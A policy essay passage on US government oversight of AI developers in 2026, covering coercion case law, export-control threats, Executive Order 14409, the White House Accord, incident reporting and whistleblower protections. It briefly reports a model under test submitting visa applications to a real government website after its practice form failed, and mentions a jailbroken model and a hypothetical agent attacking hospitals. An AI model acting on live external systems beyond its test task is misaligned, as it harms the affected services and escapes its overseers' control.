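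The plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) had a harder task. They accused federal officials of pressing social media companies to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. Six justices dismissed the case because the companies had their own reasons for removing posts, and the plaintiffs couldn't connect particular removals to particular government requests. The justices didn't decide whether the officials had gone too far.

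A researcher who loses access to a model after the White House privately calls its developer would probably face the same problem. The developer would have a better case because it knows what officials said, but it may not want to sue people whose goodwill it needs. Written records of officials' requests would help both.

Public criticism alone isn't enough to show coercion. In July 2026 a senior official attacked the regulatory views of Dean Ball, who by then worked at OpenAI, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026). Officials are allowed to disagree with a company's staff, even if the company might take the criticism as a warning. To distinguish persuasion from threats, many lower courts consider the official's wording, the official's power over the company, whether the official mentioned consequences, and how the company understood the message.

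### What Emil Michael said about export controls

Remarks by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, are a more borderline case. On 19 October 2026, The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reported an interview in which he vowed to use export controls and other tools against companies that didn't cooperate with the government.

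Michael's quoted words are less definite than the headline. Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, reports that the interviewers asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to do that, and he said they were. He also promised that the administration would "act with urgency should there ever be a real issue". A Korean account, SBS News' *백악관 SIF 공동의장 "정부 비협조 AI 기업 제어할 것"*, includes the tools he listed, which ranged from limits on technology that could help an adversary to limits on foreigners' use of the software. Neither account quotes him using the word "cooperate".

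The difference matters because a company can refuse a request without creating any danger. But the difference is unclear in Michael's own example. By his account, Anthropic refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours. Rasser describes a scramble of about 24 hours before the order, so officials may have examined the danger earlier. Two hours would still have left little time to consider a repair.

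A court probably wouldn't treat these remarks alone as illegal coercion, because Michael didn't demand that anyone stop saying something. The remarks could become important evidence if an official later asked a company to change its model's political answers.

### Executive Order 14409

The June 2026 order on advanced AI, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), set up the voluntary system for showing new models to the government. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of models' cyber abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers who take part can help choose the trusted partners that get early access.

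Section 3(c), the clause against mandatory licensing, provides that "nothing in this section" authorises a requirement for government permission to develop or release a model. This is narrower than a ban on licensing, because section 5(a) leaves officials' powers under other laws untouched. Section 5(c) also prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court. The administration used export controls against Anthropic ten days after signing the order, and doing so did not breach its text.

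Dean Ball concluded in Hyperdimensional that, in practice, leading developers now need the government's explicit approval. *License To Model*, a law firm's article published on Mondaq, similarly describes a voluntary framework backed by the threat of immediate export controls. One forced withdrawal is limited evidence of a general policy, but developers planning a release have good reason to take it into account.

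Outsiders can't see what developers are agreeing to. On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to ask the president to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026). They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but wanted to know the standards and procedures. They also worried that rules shared only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller developers. The signatories included the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress, so the request would be hard to dismiss as partisan.

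### The Accord and the two task forces

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. Each company promised four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

- internal controls on what its models can do, including whether they hack other systems
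- an internal team to check those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of the board to oversee the work and see that the company fixes problems

The executives accepted that it might "make sense to codify these steps" in law later. The Accord doesn't appoint a government auditor or set a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Its auditors could catch a company hiding a dangerous model, but they have no role in checking whether the government treats that company fairly.

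Five days later the president announced the Super Intelligence Force. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* names its leaders as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Michael. They report to the president and his chief of staff. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* notes that the announcement did not indicate the group's authority or oversight duties.

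The Force soon made demands anyway. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real State Department website after a practice form failed to load. According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), the Force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It put Michael in charge of designing the reporting process. The next day NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents, including notifying the government. A company could reasonably be unsure whether it has to report.

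Putting Michael in charge of reports may also discourage companies from making them. Anthropic reported the visa applications itself, and prompt reports like that are the best warning the government can get. A company has less reason to volunteer bad news to an official who discusses export controls as a punishment. Aviation regulators faced a similar problem, and the United States has long had NASA, rather than the agency that can fine pilots, collect their confidential safety reports.

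The Justice Department set up its own task force under a memo of 13 October. It will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommend priorities and work with the Super Intelligence Force. At its request, prosecutors should notify it when they want to open an AI investigation and before they bring charges or settle. National Law Review notes that the memo doesn't appear to require the task force's approval. Coordination could help prosecutors treat similar companies alike, but it also gives well-connected companies another place to lobby and political appointees an early chance to encourage or discourage a case.

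### The argument over flexibility

Officials have a serious argument for keeping these arrangements loose. In September Michael said he preferred to let companies release products and then enforce existing law when something went wrong, according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. He doubted that any regulation would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. MeriTalk reports that Kupor told CNBC companies should test their products, outside auditors could report to the companies' boards, and the government should be able to verify the results. Kupor also argued that slowing American companies wouldn't stop other countries. A detailed statute could be out of date within months, while a voluntary system can change as officials learn.

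The Cato Institute argues that all the new duties fall on companies. No statute specific to AI requires the government to meet a threshold before removing a model, to publish its reasons or to hear an appeal. A president could therefore punish a company for its opinions while claiming that its product is dangerous. Cato also suggests that agreements made under such a threat may not really be voluntary.

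Companies can still bring constitutional claims, and Anthropic has won one, so Cato goes too far in writing that a company has no way to turn to the courts. But Cato's main criticism is sound, and officials could act on it and keep much of the flexibility they want. They can decide quickly which model to suspend and write down their reasons the next day. The need for speed also doesn't explain why a framework due by August was still unpublished in October.

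### Inspectors, legislators and technical bodies

An inspector general can sometimes find what a court missed. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general examined four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to the Trump campaign, all of which the secret surveillance court had approved. He found 17 significant errors and omissions, because he could compare the applications with the FBI's own files. But the president can dismiss inspectors general. In January 2025 President Trump removed more than a dozen of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge ruled that September that he had broken the law, but she didn't reinstate them.

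Congress's own researchers found important gaps in the June order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order doesn't define "covered frontier model" and provides no new money for the work. But a single member of Congress can only ask for documents. Subpoenas usually need the support of a committee's chair or majority, who may belong to the president's party. A drafter can require officials to send certain documents to both parties automatically, so that nobody needs to win a vote to get them.

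Technical bodies can assess how dangerous a model is, which is the question judges and legislators find hardest. The government's main centre for testing AI is part of the Commerce Department, which also issues export controls. A secretary who has already suspended a model is the wrong person to supervise tests of whether the suspension was justified, even if the centre's staff are excellent.

Rasser proposes a separate agency, created by statute, with its own emergency powers and safeguards against industry influence. He rejects the objection that companies would capture it, pointing out that a warning from one company's researchers led to the shutdown of another's models in June. He has a point, but a permanent agency would give companies a lasting target for lobbying. They would have less reason to capture a small testing body with no power to suspend anything.

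### Whistleblowers and the press

Several laws protect people who report AI dangers. Most cover misconduct by companies better than misuse of power by the government.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Does it cover government misuse? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers' staff who assess or manage the most serious risks | Catastrophic danger from the developer's work, or breaches of the act | Generally not |
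| California's general whistleblower law | Employees in the state | Violations of law | Possibly, if officials broke a specific law |
| Federal law on contractors | Employees of companies with federal contracts | Lawbreaking or abuse of authority related to a contract | Only if it concerns a contract |
| US Whistleblower Protection Act | Most federal employees outside the FBI and intelligence agencies | Lawbreaking, abuse of authority, serious public danger | Yes |
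| EU whistleblower directive, extended to the AI Act in August 2026 | Workers in companies and public bodies | Breaches of the AI Act | Possibly, but national security is largely excluded |

Suppose a federal official asks a tester at an AI company to exaggerate a jailbreak of a rival's model so that the government can suspend the model. If she reported the request, SB 53 probably wouldn't protect her, because the danger doesn't come from her employer's work. The contractor law would protect her only if the request concerned a federal contract. A Commerce Department official who reported the same request would have much clearer protection. NSA staff, who run the classified tests, have to use separate intelligence procedures that give weaker protection.

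The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in the Senate in May 2025, would protect AI workers who report security flaws, dangers or violations of federal law. Congress could add a sentence covering officials' requests to falsify, hide or misuse a safety finding. The protection should extend to classified reports made to an inspector or to designated members of Congress from both parties, since neither route reveals the details to attackers.

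Going to a journalist is riskier, though federal employees can sometimes do so lawfully if the information isn't classified and no statute forbids its release. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had told a reporter that the government was cutting security on flights during a hijacking alert. SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to the press. Still, journalists often learn of a measure before any formal reviewer does. Rasser notes that the June letter to Anthropic was never officially public and that its contents are known because Bloomberg reported them.

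### A review timetable for a suspension order

The following timetable could apply to the hypothetical order that suspends an AI agent after it attacks hospitals. The reviews are in addition to the votes needed to extend the order. The technical panel checks the danger, a congressional committee chaired by the opposition checks officials' conduct, and a judge enforces the deadlines.

| Day | Documents required | Questions | Signs of misuse | If officials don't answer |
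| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The signed order and its legal basis; the type of danger; who tested it and when; a list of data taken | Is the danger specific? Does the order cover only the service that causes it? | The file discusses the company's opinions or a contract dispute | The judge suspends the order unless the documents arrive within 48 hours |
| 14 | The panel's report; the same test on rival services; alternatives considered; conditions for lifting the order | Does the attack still work? What must the company repair? | Nobody has repeated the test, or new reasons have replaced the first ones | The order ends |
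| 60 | Tests of the repair; a log of officials' contacts with the company and its rivals; harm to users | Why is ordinary law still not enough? Who gains from the suspension? | The conditions keep changing, or officials use the data for something else | The order ends, and officials need new evidence to issue another |
| 180 | A full public account; an inspector's report; proof that officials returned the data; a reason for each remaining secret | Was the danger real? Did the order reduce it? What is still in force? | The restriction continues as an informal request or under another law | Remaining instructions lapse, unexplained secrets become public, and a judge can order the data returned |

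The day-60 and day-180 reviews take place even if the order has already ended. Otherwise, a department could avoid them by lifting the order on day 59 and asking the company to keep the service closed voluntarily.

The default is gentler on day 1 because missing documents are then only weak evidence about the danger. Suppose that ending the suspension would cost hospitals $50 million a week if the danger is real, while keeping it costs users and the company $5 million a week either way. The suspension is worth keeping if the chance that the danger is real exceeds 5 / 50, or 10%. On the first day, that chance may well be above 10% even if an overworked official has forgotten a form. After two months, a department that can't produce a single repeated test probably doesn't have good evidence of the danger.

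A sign of misuse doesn't always mean the order should end. A kitchen with rats should stay closed even if the mayor closed it out of revenge. If the tests on day 14 show that two rival services are as vulnerable as the one under the order, the judge could give the secretary 48 hours to treat all three alike or explain the difference. The committee could ask who decided to leave the rivals out of the order.

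### Returning data, lifting secrecy and paying compensation

The list of data from day 1 makes it possible to check that the data has been returned. It should include copies sent to contractors, other agencies and foreign governments. An inspector, rather than the department, should confirm that each holder has returned or deleted its copies. Officials shouldn't destroy their own emails, drafts and test records along with the data, because those may be the only evidence of misuse. They can seal the company's confidential details and keep the rest for the courts and the archives.

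An emergency AI order should set a separate end date for secrecy. Under the 2009 executive order on classification, officials who can't name an earlier date or event for releasing information normally choose ten years. That is far too long for a software flaw that a company can repair in three weeks. An AI order could instead make the technical finding public 30 days after the repair and let a judge extend the secrecy of a particular passage that would still help an attacker. The 2009 order also forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, so the committee should ask who classified each document and why.

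A company can't count on compensation under existing law. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Supreme Court made the government pay for losses at a coal mine that the government had seized during the Second World War. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), it refused to compensate gold mines that the government had ordered to close during the same war, because officials had never taken possession of them. An order to switch off an AI service looks more like the second case. A legislature that wants to compensate companies therefore has to write compensation into the statute.

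Suppose the suspended service normally earns a profit of $400,000 a day. The panel confirms a repair on day 31, so the secretary has to lift the order by day 32, but she leaves it in force until day 60. The company gets no compensation for the first 32 days, when the danger was real or she still had time to act. It can claim $400,000 for each of the other 28 days, or $11.2 million. If the panel had never confirmed the danger, the claim would start on day 1.

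Compensation could make officials too cautious about suspending a dangerous service. Paying it from general public funds, and only when the danger was not confirmed or a deadline was missed, reduces that problem. Customers should also have a claim, at least for direct costs such as restoring lost appointments. A clinic that had nothing to do with the attack can lose proportionally as much as the developer, and it is much less likely to have a lawyer tracking the deadlines.
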